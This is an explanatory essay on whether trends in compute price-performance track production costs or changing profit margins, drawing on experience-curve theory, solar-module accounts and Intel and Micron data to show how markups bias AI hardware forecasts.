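# Whether falling compute prices measure falling costs, and what this means for AI forecasts

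## What compute price trends measure and why forecasters use them

Price-performance is the computing performance a buyer gets per dollar. AI Impacts estimated in 2019 that the price-performance of general-purpose processors had grown about tenfold every eight years since 1940. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, uses this estimate as a point of comparison for newer chips. People who forecast AI progress extend such trends to work out how much computation developers will be able to afford.

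These trends are based on prices, which depend on the seller's margin as well as the cost of production. Suppose a company sells an AI chip for $30,000 and, two years later, sells a successor with twice the performance at the same price, so price-performance has doubled. If each chip costs $5,000 to make, the whole gain comes from better engineering. If the successor costs $10,000 to make, the production cost per unit of performance hasn't changed, and the buyer's gain comes entirely from a thinner margin. If it costs $7,000, the gain comes from both. The buyer pays the same in every case, but the source of the gain affects how long the trend can continue. Engineers may keep improving chips for a long time, whereas a company that has already halved its ratio of price to cost can't do so many more times before it sells at a loss.

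### Price, production cost and markup

The price is what a buyer pays for a chip, for an hour of its use, or for a quantity of model output. Production cost is what the seller spends to make one more unit, and it excludes research and development unless stated. The markup is the price divided by the production cost. The gross margin is the share of the price that remains after the production cost. It follows that

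price = production cost × markup, where markup = 1 / (1 − gross margin).

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the production cost of a recent chip from Nvidia, the company that dominates the market for AI hardware. A production cost of $6,400 and a gross margin of about 80% imply a markup of 5 and a price of about $32,000. If Nvidia accepted a margin of 60%, the markup would fall to 2.5 and the price to $16,000. Price-performance would double, but cost-performance, which is computing performance per dollar of production cost, would not change because the chip would cost the same to make.

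When a seller's gross margin is already very high, a change of a few percentage points can move the price a good deal. For a product whose cost stays the same, a rise in margin from 20% to 30% raises the price by 14%, but a rise from 80% to 90% doubles it.

A high gross margin is also different from a high profit. Epoch AI's estimate of the B200's production cost covers the processor silicon, memory, the packaging that joins them, parts lost to defects and some auxiliary components. It excludes research and development and software, which Nvidia has to pay for out of the margin.

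### How researchers build a price-performance trend

To estimate a trend in compute prices, a researcher chooses a measure of performance, divides it by each chip's inflation-adjusted price and fits a curve through the results. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a typical example. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train most AI models. For each GPU, the chart shows the theoretical maximum number of calculations per second, at a standard precision of 32 bits, divided by the purchase price in 2024 dollars. This price excludes the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings.

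Performance figures come from the manufacturers' specification sheets. Prices are harder to find, and Epoch AI fills in many of them from news coverage and archives of hardware prices. They are hardest to find for the chips that matter most to AI. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that Nvidia typically announces no retail price for its top datacenter chips and that large customers negotiate their own deals. They call the release price "more of a theoretical economic notion" than a published number, and they had to drop roughly a third of their 102 chips from the per-dollar analysis. Even a reported price can be a range. TechRadar reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a chip from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, at between $30,000 and $40,000. Using the lower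 price makes the price-performance figure one third higher than using the upper one.

There is no standard way to adjust compute prices for inflation. Our World in Data uses the US consumer price index, Epoch AI has used a producer price index for the data industry in one comparison, and Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust at all. The choice matters little over short periods. In Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025, growth is 49% a year with inflation adjustment and 45% without it.

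The last step is to fit an exponential curve,

Y = α e^(βt),

where Y is performance per dollar, t is the year, and α and β are the numbers that the regression estimates. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 40.8% a year for 16-bit performance per dollar, which corresponds to a β of 0.34 and a doubling time of two years. The date is the only explanatory variable in such a regression. Any steady change in margins over the period therefore ends up in β, together with the engineering.

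### Performance measures and the choice of chips

The result depends heavily on the number format, which determines how many bits a chip uses for each value. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. AI models work well at low precision, so designers have added circuits (tensor cores, in Nvidia's term) that multiply matrices of short numbers very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compares these formats with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip and finds average speedups of about 8 times for 16-bit numbers, 13 times for 8-bit and 18 times for 4-bit. Anyone who can use these formats benefits from the speedups, but designers cannot keep halving the number of bits indefinitely.

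Changing the number format partway through a trend makes such one-off steps look like steady growth. "Huang's law", Nvidia's own account of its progress, compares 16-bit performance in 2016 with 4-bit performance in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that raw performance grew 138% a year by this comparison, but at most 73% a year when they hold the format fixed. Epoch AI's newer series avoids this problem by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no improvement.

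Peak performance is a further simplification. Training runs use between 20% and 70% of the theoretical maximum, according to Epoch AI's 2023 study. The growth rate would be unaffected if that share stayed constant, but chips' speed at fetching data from memory has grown more slowly than their calculation speed, and some workloads have to wait for the data. The following rates all come from Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset of Nvidia datacenter chips released between 2007 and 2025. "Sparsity" is a mode that doubles a chip's peak speed when at least half of the values in each small group are zero.

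| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculation, with sparsity | 49.7% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit calculation | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit calculation | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

Users whose work depends on memory bandwidth have therefore seen far less improvement per dollar than the headline figures show, even before accounting for profit margins.

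The measured trend also depends on which chips are included. In its 2022 study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years overall, every 2.07 years among models common in machine learning research, and every 2.95 years among each month's top GPUs. It suspected that the faster rate in machine learning came partly from laboratories spending more to get better chips, which reflects little change in the hardware itself. Del Sozzo and colleagues report a figure of 41% a year for 16-bit calculation, compared with an earlier Epoch AI figure of 30%, and attribute much of the gap to similar choices. They include only Nvidia's datacenter line and treat tensor cores as a continuation of the older circuits, whereas Epoch AI pooled many kinds of device and analysed tensor performance separately.

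### Purchase prices, rental prices and token prices

Forecasts use prices for three different things. One is a chip bought outright, priced either as a bare module or as a share of a complete server. Dividing the chip's speed by this price gives calculations *per second* per dollar. Working out the total number of calculations per dollar also requires an assumption about how long the chip will stay in use. Epoch AI's 2023 study assumed two years.

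The rental price is the charge for using one accelerator (any chip built to train or run AI models, including Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) for one hour. It has to cover wear on the chip, electricity, the building and the cloud company's margin. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of large training runs first from cloud rental rates and then from the depreciation of purchased hardware plus energy. The rental-based estimates were about twice as high on average, but the two sets grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 and 2.4 times a year respectively. A markup that stays roughly constant raises prices without changing their trend.

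That assumption is sometimes built into the data. Google's TPUs had no sale price when Epoch AI wrote its 2023 study, so the study used Google's rental rates and assumed that 40% of the price was profit. If the actual margin had fallen from 40% to 20%, the method would have counted the price cut as an improvement in the chip.

The token price is what a provider charges for a given amount of text that a model reads or writes. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) It depends on the price of an accelerator hour, the number of tokens the provider can process in that hour, and the provider's markup. More efficient models and software raise the number of tokens per hour even on old chips, so the token price can fall without any change in hardware. Cost can also fall faster than price. In May 2026 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described a steep decline in the cost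 of producing a token, which it called a key reason for rising margins at the large AI laboratories.

### One firm's cost is another firm's price

Several companies stand between raw silicon and a chatbot's answer, and each of them sets a price.

| Seller | What it sells | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory (such as TSMC) | Processor silicon and packaging | Manufacturing tools |
| Memory maker | High-bandwidth memory | Manufacturing tools |
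| Chip designer (such as Nvidia) | Accelerators and servers | Silicon, packaging, memory |
| Cloud company (such as Amazon) | Accelerator hours | Accelerators, buildings, electricity |
| Model provider (such as OpenAI) | Tokens | Accelerator hours, or its own accelerators |

A chip's production cost is the cost to a particular firm, and it depends on what that firm's suppliers charge. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs Nvidia $6,400 to produce. The largest item is memory, at $2,900, which is the price the memory makers charge Nvidia. If they raise that price because memory is scarce, Nvidia's production cost rises even though making the chip takes no more silicon or labour. The same holds further up the supply chain. Hutcheson's *AI’s Technology Treadmill Business Model* includes a reader's question about whether TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, needs high margins partly because ASML,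 which makes its lithography machines, has them too.

Markups multiply along the supply chain. A designer with an 80% margin sells a chip for 5 times its production cost. A cloud company with a 40% margin charges about 1.7 times its own costs. The hardware portion of a rental customer's bill is therefore more than 8 times the chip's production cost.

Chip prices are harder to compare when some companies design chips for their own use. Epoch AI's series on chip sales counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price, but Google's and Amazon's at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI points out that some of the in-house chips' apparent advantage in price-performance therefore comes from the absence of Nvidia's margin. If in-house chips took a larger share of the market, average price-performance would rise without any advance in engineering.

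Prices can also be below cost. Sequoia Capital's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, written from an investor's point of view, argues that the big cloud companies subsidise their customers through low prices for model access and bundled credits. Such a subsidy would make the token price understate costs, whereas a high profit margin would make it overstate them.

### What forecasters do with the trends

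Forecasters most often use compute price trends to convert spending into computation. They can project a company's spending more easily than the number of calculations in a future training run, so they multiply the projected budget by price-performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes price-performance as determining how much computation a given investment buys. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second and costs about $40,000, or roughly 10^18 operations per dollar in a year. At that rate, $1 billion of hardware provides about 10^27 operations a year.

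For later years, forecasters have to assume a growth rate, and small differences in that rate compound. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) extends a rate of about 27% a year over fifteen years to get a 38-fold improvement. At 20% a year, which the paper describes as more realistic for the longer historical trend, the improvement would be about 15-fold.

Forecasters also ask how the price of a fixed capability, such as a certain test score, will change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the yearly fall in that price by the yearly gain in hardware price-performance and attributes the remainder to better algorithms. Cottier and colleagues use the hardware trend as a depreciation rate, with a chip keeping about 72% of its value after a year because newer chips offer more performance for the money.

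Price is the right figure for some of these purposes. A developer who buys chips this year pays Nvidia's margin whether or not it is justified, and a used chip loses value when a better offer appears, whatever made that offer possible. Problems arise when forecasters extrapolate past growth in price-performance, treating it as a measure of the pace of engineering. Forecasts that count chips are less exposed to this problem. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), for example, projects the world's supply of AI computation from bottlenecks in production.

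Analysts of many other technologies face the same choice between prices and costs when they use an experience curve. This is the rule that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. At a rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 to make at the thousandth unit will cost $80 at the two-thousandth and $64 at the four-thousandth. An experience curve tracks cost against cumulative output, while a price-performance trend tracks price-performance over calendar time. The two are related because if cumulative output grows by a steady percentage every year, a cost that follows the experience curve also falls by a steady percentage every year. Although the rule describes costs, companies rarely publish what their products cost to make, so analysts usually fit the curve to prices, a substitution that critics have long disputed.

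## The price-cost confound in experience curves, and its algebra

The formula for an experience curve is

C = C₁ (Q / Q₁)^(−b).

Here C is the unit cost, Q is cumulative output, C₁ and Q₁ are their starting values, and b is the learning coefficient. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.415, the learning rate is 25%. Many authors label a curve by the share of the cost that remains after a doubling, so a 75% curve has a learning rate of 25%, and a lower label means faster progress.

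An experience curve fitted to prices gives the correct slope for costs only if price stays in a fixed proportion to cost. The Boston Consulting Group, which named the experience curve, noticed early on that many products' prices don't behave this way.

### The Boston Consulting Group's two price patterns

Bruce Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* describes how the consultancy arrived at the idea in 1966. Manufacturers already knew that the labour for a repetitive task, such as assembling aircraft, fell by 10 to 15% with each doubling of output. The consultants suspected that total cost followed a similar rule. Their main evidence was semiconductor prices, which they got from the Electronic Industries Association and compared with the industry's cumulative output. Henderson was also wary of company accounts, because the choice to book spending as an expense or an investment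 can distort the apparent change in cost.

Some semiconductor prices fell steadily, by about 25% per doubling after adjusting for inflation. Others stayed flat in current dollars for long periods, then began a long, steep decline. Henderson (1974), in *The Experience Curve Reviewed*, reports both patterns in other industries. He says the prices of crushed limestone and integrated circuits fell in parallel with costs, while the prices of gas ranges and polyvinyl chloride, a plastic, stayed flat at first and then fell steeply. He thought that most new or fast-growing products in the United States had this flat phase, and that almost all Japanese prices fell in parallel with costs.

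Henderson attributes the flat phase to the leading company, which holds its price constant while its cost falls, so its margin widens. The wide margin attracts competitors, who start with high costs but gain experience quickly because they are growing from a small base. A competitor whose cost has fallen well below the market price can undercut the leader and still make a modest profit. Henderson says the steep phase can also begin when new entrants grow fast enough to take all of the market's growth, or when a recession leaves the industry with too much capacity.

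In the following invented example, the true learning rate is 25% throughout. The price stays at $100 for three doublings, then falls until the gross margin returns to its original 20%.

| Doublings of output | Production cost | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $100 | 20% |
| 1 | $60 | $100 | 40% |
| 2 | $45 | $100 | 55% |
| 3 | $34 | $100 | 66% |
| 4 | $25 | $49 | 48% |
| 5 | $19 | $24 | 20% |

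An analyst who fitted a curve to the prices over the first three doublings would find no learning. Over the last two, the price falls by 51% per doubling, about twice the true rate. The analyst might well conclude that the industry had made a technical breakthrough at the third doubling, even though production cost kept falling at the same rate. Comparing the first row with the last gives the correct rate, 25% per doubling, because the margin is the same in both.

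The International Energy Agency's book *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* also covers price-cost cycles. Two researchers later managed to compare prices with costs quarter by quarter in one energy industry, solar panels.

### A test with the accounts of solar manufacturers

From 1979 to 2010, the price of solar modules closely followed an 80% curve. In 2011 alone, the price fell by 40%, much faster than the curve implied. Reichelstein and Sahoo (2016) asked in *Relating Product Prices to Long-Run Marginal Cost* how much of the drop came from cheaper production and how much from manufacturers having built too many factories.

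They compared prices with long-run marginal cost, the price at which a company just recovers everything it spends on a unit, including a return on its factories. This measure is broader than production cost because it also covers equipment, research and selling expenses. In a competitive industry with the right amount of capacity, the price should equal long-run marginal cost. With too much capacity, the price can fall below that, because companies have already paid for their factories and lose less by running them than by leaving them idle. The gap between price and long-run marginal cost therefore measures the effect of excess capacity.

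Reichelstein and Sahoo write long-run marginal cost as

LMC = w + f + cΔ,

where w is the variable cost per watt of panel capacity, f is the fixed operating cost, c is the cost of factory capacity, and Δ is an adjustment for corporate tax.

They estimated w and f from the 2008 to 2013 quarterly reports of ten manufacturers, which together held about 35% of the market. These reports give the cost of goods sold, which includes goods made in earlier quarters, so the authors had to derive the cost of each quarter's production. They divided the cost of goods sold by the number of watts sold to get an average cost per watt, then divided the value of the inventory by this average to get the number of watts in stock. Sales plus the change in stock gave the number of watts produced. From these figures they derived the quarter's total manufacturing cost, subtracted depreciation and divided by output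 to get what they call the core manufacturing cost, which consists of materials, labour and factory overhead. They then added research and selling expenses per watt.

The cost of capacity, c, is like a rent, the amount an owner of factory equipment would have to charge each year to break even over the equipment's life. New equipment was getting cheaper by about 24% a year, so an owner had to earn more in the early years, before cheaper machines competed. *Relating Product Prices to Long-Run Marginal Cost* calculates a cost of $0.16 per watt for the end of 2013. The same formula would give only about $0.06 if equipment prices were constant. The result also depends on assumptions such as a ten-year life and a 13% cost of capital. Parsons (2018) reworks the equation in *Discussion of “Relating Product Prices to Long-Run Marginal Cost”* to make the modelling choices easier to see.

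Prices and costs stayed close until early 2011. Prices then dropped below costs, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the ten quarters from mid-2011 to the end of 2013. Reichelstein and Sahoo attribute this gap to excess capacity but don't express it as a share of the total price fall.

In their data, the median price fell from $4.15 per watt at the start of 2008 to $0.67 at the end of 2013, a factor of 6.2. Median long-run marginal cost fell from $3.98 to $0.80, a factor of 5.0. The remaining factor of 1.24 reflects the price moving from 4% above cost to 16% below it. By a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale, this change in margin accounts for about 12% of the price fall, and lower costs account for the rest.

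How much the margin changed depends on which cost one uses. The median core manufacturing cost fell from $3.13 to $0.52, almost in proportion to the price, so the gross margin over that cost fell only slightly, from about 25% to 22%. An industry's gross margin can thus stay nearly the same even when its prices no longer cover the cost of its factories.

Excess capacity made prices fall faster than costs, but costs also fell quickly. The paper's preferred estimate for core manufacturing cost is a 62% curve, or a fall of 38% per doubling, compared with 20% for the historical price curve. The paper also finds that equipment costs fell faster than an 80% curve would imply. These estimates are compatible with the historical curve because that curve covers three decades of prices, whereas the estimates cover six years in which technology improved unusually fast and the industry overbuilt.

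The 62% figure is less certain than the price gap. Much of the uncertainty comes from polysilicon, the industry's main raw material, which became scarce and expensive around 2008 and much cheaper later. Module makers record what they pay for polysilicon as a cost, but in a shortage part of that payment is their suppliers' profit. Reichelstein and Sahoo therefore left out the quarters when the polysilicon price fell sharply. A stricter version of their regression, which also excludes any fall in cost between the two calmer periods, yields a 73.5% curve.

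A year earlier, Reichelstein and Sahoo (2015), in *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, had estimated a 74% curve. Their stricter estimate was 87.5%, a slower decline than the historical price curve. One difference is that the 2015 version measured experience by the ten companies' own cumulative output and the 2016 version by the whole industry's. The revision changed the forecast of whether the US government's target of $0.50 per watt by 2020 would be met at prices that covered costs, from unlikely in 2015 to likely in 2016. Both versions find that prices fell below long-run marginal cost in 2012 and 2013.

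### Two other faults of experience curves

Even an analyst with perfect cost data can misjudge how much of the improvement depends on output. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, examines progress that would have happened without any extra output, for instance because an industry adopts an invention from elsewhere. Suppose such progress lowers cost by h a year, and learning lowers it by b times the growth rate of output, g. Nordhaus assumes that prices stay proportional to costs, which sets the price-cost confound aside. The price then falls at the rate

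p = h + bg.

Output grows partly because the price falls and partly for other reasons, such as rising incomes:

g = εp + z,

where ε is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%) and z is the growth in demand that has nothing to do with price. Solving the two equations gives the slope that an analyst would find by fitting an experience curve to the data:

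β = p / g = (h + bz) / (εh + z).

If h is 1% a year, z is 4%, ε is 1 and there is no learning (b = 0), the estimated slope is 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13%. With the same h, z and ε, a true b of 0.25 gives an estimated slope of 0.4, so a true learning rate of 16% is estimated as 24%. The estimate is correct when h is zero. When h is positive, the estimate is too high as long as ε times b is below 1.

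Nordhaus also fitted curves to data from 34 US industries. Only four of the learning coefficients fell within the plausible range of 0 to 0.5. When he added a time trend to allow for other progress, the new coefficients were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (0.009).

Causation can also run from price to output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. In Nordhaus's equations the extreme case is z = 0, where demand grows only because the price falls. As long as some outside progress starts the process, the slope is then 1/ε, whatever the value of b. An analyst can therefore use the slope to estimate how buyers respond to price, but not how producers respond to experience.

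To avoid this problem, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied US military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on battlefield needs and prices had little influence on output. The wartime data also helped them separate the effect of experience from that of time. In peacetime, cumulative output usually grows so smoothly that a regression can hardly distinguish it from a time trend, but wartime production rose quickly and later fell. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the labour needed per car continued to decline.

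Lafond and colleagues combined three datasets, one of which contains early and late unit costs for 523 products. They attribute roughly half of the fall in cost to experience and half to a general trend over time, with large differences between products. The price-cost confound was probably small here because the government renegotiated contracts after checking actual production costs, and typically allowed a profit of 5 to 13%.

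The slope of a trend plotted against time measures the total rate of cost reduction, h + bg, so neither outside progress nor reverse causation biases it. A forecaster can extend the trend without knowing how the total splits between the two terms, as long as output keeps growing at the same rate. If output growth changes, the forecaster needs to know the split. For example, if h is 10% a year and b is 0.3, cost falls by 25% a year when output grows by 50% a year, but by only 16% a year when output growth slows to 20%. A change in the markup, by contrast, distorts the measured slope whether the trend is plotted against time or output.

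### How a changing markup biases a trend

Since price is production cost times markup, taking logarithms gives

growth in price = growth in cost + growth in markup.

This is exact for continuously compounded rates. With ordinary annual percentages, one multiplies the growth factors. Price-performance is performance divided by price, and so

growth in price-performance = growth in cost-performance − growth in markup.

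The learning coefficient estimated from prices equals the true coefficient minus the ratio of markup growth to growth in cumulative output. In the invented example above, this ratio equaled the true coefficient during the flat phase, making the estimate zero.

In the exponential trend Y = α e^(βt), a constant markup of any size lowers α, the level of price-performance, but does not change β, its growth rate. A very high margin today is therefore not by itself evidence that the past trend is wrong, since one also has to know the margin at the start.

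Suppose a chip company's gross margin rises from 60% to 75% over five years. Its markup, meaning price divided by production cost, then rises from 2.5 to 4, a factor of 1.6, or about 10% a year. If price-performance grew by 30% a year over those years, cost-performance, or performance per dollar of production cost, grew by 43% a year. Price-performance therefore doubled every 2.6 years, and cost-performance doubled every 1.9 years. In this case, a forecaster who relies on prices underestimates engineering progress.

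Now suppose the margin falls from 75% to 50%. The markup drops from 4 to 2, and the price of an unchanged product halves. If this takes two years while cost-performance keeps growing by 30% a year, price-performance grows by 84% a year. A forecaster who extends that rate for another five years expects a 21-fold improvement, but if the margin stays at 50%, the improvement will be 3.7-fold.

### Why bounded margins limit the error, and where the argument fails

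In *The Experience Curve Reviewed* (1974), Henderson answers worries about using prices by arguing that prices must roughly parallel costs over time, since margins would otherwise widen without end or turn negative. If margins do stay within bounds, the total error is limited, and a longer window spreads it over more years.

For illustration, suppose the gross margin always lies between 50% and 80%. (Realistic bounds would have to come from the accounts of companies such as Intel, Micron and Nvidia.) The markup then lies between 2 and 5, so it can't change by more than a factor of 2.5, however long the window is. The table gives the largest error this allows in the annual growth factor. In logarithmic terms, the largest error for a regression line is 1.5 times that for a comparison of the first year with the last, and it occurs when the markup jumps from one end of its range to the other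 halfway through the window.

| Length of window | Largest error, first year against last | Largest error, regression line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 36% a year | 58% a year |
| 5 years | 20% a year | 32% a year |
| 10 years | 10% a year | 15% a year |
| 20 years | 5% a year | 7% a year |
| 40 years | 2% a year | 3.5% a year |

If cost-performance grows 30% a year, comparing prices at the start and end of a ten-year window could show growth of anywhere from 19% to 42% a year. Over a period as long as the one AI Impacts studied, from 1940 to 2019, the same bounds would allow an error of only about 1% a year.

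The solar data also fit Henderson's argument. The change in markup accounts for about 12% of the price fall over the full six years. It accounts for about a fifth of the fall between early 2011, when price and cost were roughly equal, and the end of 2013.

The argument works better for falling margins than for rising ones. Companies can't sell below production cost for long, so the markup has a floor near 1, but it grows without limit as the gross margin approaches 100%. Only competition or buyers' willingness to pay can stop the increase, and Henderson observed that prices could stay flat for a long time before a competitor forced them down.

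Many of the trends used in AI forecasting are also too short for the errors to average out. Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025, which shows growth of 49% a year, covers only about two years. If gross margins had risen from 70% to 75% in that time, the increase would have hidden almost 10% a year of cost improvement, and cost-performance would have grown by 63% a year.

Analysts often look for the point where a trend sped up and extrapolate only from what follows, so even a long series leaves them with a short window. They can't tell from prices alone whether the break comes from engineering or from margins. In the invented example, the price curve bends sharply at the third doubling even though the cost curve doesn't bend at all. The 2011 fall in solar prices had both causes, and Reichelstein and Sahoo needed company accounts to separate them.

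Even with a perfectly measured growth rate, a forecast can still start from the wrong level. Suppose the markup is 5 today and returns to its long-run average of 2.5 within five years. Price-performance will then double once on top of the trend, which adds about 15% a year over those five years. The size of this error depends on how unusual today's markup is, and more earlier data won't reduce it.

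The bounds widen when several companies in a supply chain raise their margins together. Suppose a shortage allows memory makers to increase their gross margin from 40% to 60%, which raises the price of memory by half. Memory makes up about 45% of the B200's production cost, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the designer's cost per chip rises by 23%. If the designer's margin rises from 60% to 75% at the same time, the price of the chip almost doubles. An analyst who corrects only for the designer's margin will mistake the remaining 23% for a real increase in cost, much as solar manufacturers' accounts include the high price of scarce polysilicon. In a boom, the same surge in demand can raise the margins of memory makers, chip designers and cloud companies together, whereas margins that moved independently would often offset one another. When supply catches up, all of these margins can fall at once.

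## What company accounts show about earlier chip prices

Economists have compared prices with costs for two chip makers, Intel and Micron. Intel dominated the market for microprocessors, the main processors in personal computers, and Micron was the only major American producer of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. The economists combined the companies' accounts with industry estimates of prices, costs and shipments to examine how much of the fall in chip prices between the late 1980s and 2004 came from cheaper production, how much from better chips and how much from thinner margins.

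### A price index that holds quality constant

The average price of an Intel microprocessor changed little in the 1990s, although each new model was faster than the last. To account for this improvement, economists need a constant-quality price index, which tracks the price of the same performance over time. The usual method is the matched-model index, which compares each chip's price only with the earlier price of the same chip, then averages these changes.

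In an invented example, chip A sells for $800 at launch and for $400 a year later, when chip B comes out at $800. After another year, chip B also sells for $400. The matched-model index records two halvings, one for each chip, and so falls by 75%. It ignores the step from chip A at $400 to chip B at $800. The method treats this gap as a difference in quality, on the reasoning that buyers who pay twice as much for B while A is still on sale must consider it twice as good. In logarithmic terms,

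change in average price = change in constant-quality index + change in quality.

In the example, the index falls to a quarter and quality doubles, so the price of the chip on sale halves from $800 to $400.

Suppose each chip always costs $100 to make. Every price cut lowers the markup, from 8 times cost to 4 times. If chip C replaces chip B at $800, with twice B's quality, the markup on the newest chip returns to 8 times cost. Quality has quadrupled while production cost stayed the same, which accounts for the whole 75% fall in the index. A single chip's price over its life is therefore a poor measure of engineering progress. The markup distorts the trend only if it changes across the company's whole range.

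### Intel's markup in the 1990s

Aizcorbe (2005), in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, measured this effect for Intel from 1993 to 1999. Her data came from MicroDesign Resources, a research firm that adjusted Intel's list prices for volume discounts and estimated each chip's manufacturing cost. The cost estimates include labour, materials and the depreciation of equipment and part of the building, but exclude chip design and other research and development.

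Since the average price equals the average cost per chip times the markup,

change in index = change in cost per chip + change in markup − change in quality.

| Average change per quarter | 1993–99 | 1993–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-quality price index | −24.4% | −17.1% | −29.3% |
| Cost per chip | +3.7% | +5.5% | +2.5% |
| Markup | −5.8% | −5.8% | −5.8% |
| Quality | +22.3% | +16.8% | +26.0% |

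Better quality lowered the index by about 22 points a quarter, and smaller markups lowered it by about 6. A rise in the cost per chip offset almost 4 points, so the total fall was 24 points.

The cost per chip went up because Intel kept introducing new families of chips. Within a family, costs fell quickly as engineers fit the same circuits on less silicon. The last Pentium I cost less than half as much to make as the first, but the first Pentium II cost more than twice as much to make as the last Pentium I. Faster chips within a family cost almost nothing extra to make, because Intel cut fast and slow chips from the same silicon wafer, tested them, and sold the faster ones at a higher price.

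Cost adjusted for quality fell by 18.6% a quarter (3.7 minus 22.3), compared with 24.4% for price. Compounded continuously, these rates mean that quality per dollar of price grew about 2.7-fold a year, while quality per dollar of production cost grew about 2.1-fold. Treating prices as costs would have overstated Intel's progress, but most of the apparent progress was real. Markups shrank at the same rate before and after 1995, so they don't explain why the index fell faster afterward. Faster quality improvement accounts for about 9 of the 12 extra points of decline, and slower growth in the cost per chip accounts for the other 3.

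The markup's exact share of the fall in the index is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe 2002), put the markup's contribution at 3.6 points a quarter. It gave every chip equal weight in the average markup, while the 2005 version weights chips by their sales. The annual totals in both versions allow a rough check. Intel's microprocessor revenue fell from 8.5 times manufacturing cost in 1993 to 3.7 times in 1999, as the gross margin went from 88% to 73%. That ratio of revenue to cost fell about 3.5% a quarter, close to the earlier estimate. Depending on the method, shrinking markups explain between 15% and 24% of the fall in the index.

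Estimates for single years are much less reliable. The 2002 version shows markups rising in 1994 and 1996, which slowed the index's fall, but the 2005 version shows them falling in both years. In the 2002 version, falling markups account for about 12 of the 38 points by which the index fell per quarter in 1998, when a recession in Asia weakened demand.

The measure of quality is also a problem because it comes from prices. Aizcorbe considered building a matched-model index directly from costs, but the data contain only one cost figure per chip, taken six to twelve months after its release. Such an index would have shown no change, even though the cost per megahertz of clock speed was clearly falling. She therefore assumed that markups don't affect the price gap between new and old chips. If competition had forced Intel to narrow that gap, her method would have understated the improvement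 in quality. Average clock speed, the only physical measure in the paper, rose by 9% a quarter, while quality as inferred from prices rose by 24%. Clock speed is a crude measure that misses improvements in chip design, but the difference shows how much the quality estimate depends on what buyers were willing to pay.

The same data show why an experience curve fitted to the price of one microprocessor would be misleading. A typical chip's price started at $750 to $1,000 and ended at about $100, while its manufacturing cost after the first months was $50 to $100. Even if the cost had started at $200 and dropped to $50, that drop would explain only a fraction of the fall in price. Aizcorbe points out that studies of learning in the industry typically use prices in place of costs. She considers this reasonable for memory chips, where competition keeps prices closer to costs, but clearly wrong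 for microprocessors.

### Microprocessors and memory chips from 1988 to 2004

Economists later extended the comparison to memory chips and to the years after the technology boom of the late 1990s. They started from an identity:

price per transistor = (price / cost) × (cost per transistor).

Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, and their number roughly measures what the chip can do. The constant-quality price is the price per transistor divided by an index of all other quality improvements. The economists couldn't observe these other improvements, so they calculated them as what the other terms left unexplained.

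The economists calculated the markup from the annual accounts of Intel and Micron. They used the usual formula, but with operating profit as a share of sales instead of the gross margin, so cost includes research and development and other overheads. Accounting rules at the time let companies leave employee stock options out of their costs, so the economists estimated the value of the options and deducted it from profit. They also removed Micron's personal computer business. To get the cost per transistor, they divided each company's operating cost by the number of transistors in all the microprocessors or memory chips it had shipped.

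A statistical test identified when price trends changed. For each possible date, it compared the average rate of decline before and after, and checked whether the difference was too large to be chance. For microprocessors, the test found changes in 1994 and 2001. For memory chips, it found one in 1995 and weaker evidence of another in 2001.

The table gives average annual changes in percent. The interaction term is there because ordinary percentages don't add up exactly.

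| | Constant-quality price | Markup | Cost per transistor | Interaction | Other quality and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors, 1988–94 | −30.0 | +2.8 | −32.1 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Microprocessors, 1994–2001 | −63.1 | −5.3 | −34.7 | +1.8 | −25.0 |
| Microprocessors, 2001–04 | −40.5 | +11.2 | −25.5 | −2.9 | −23.4 |
| Memory, 1990–95 | −14.9 | +14.5 | −24.6 | −3.6 | −1.2 |
| Memory, 1995–2001 | −53.6 | −14.7 | −45.0 | +6.6 | −0.5 |
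| Memory, 2001–04 | −11.1 | +10.9 | −24.8 | −2.7 | +5.5 |

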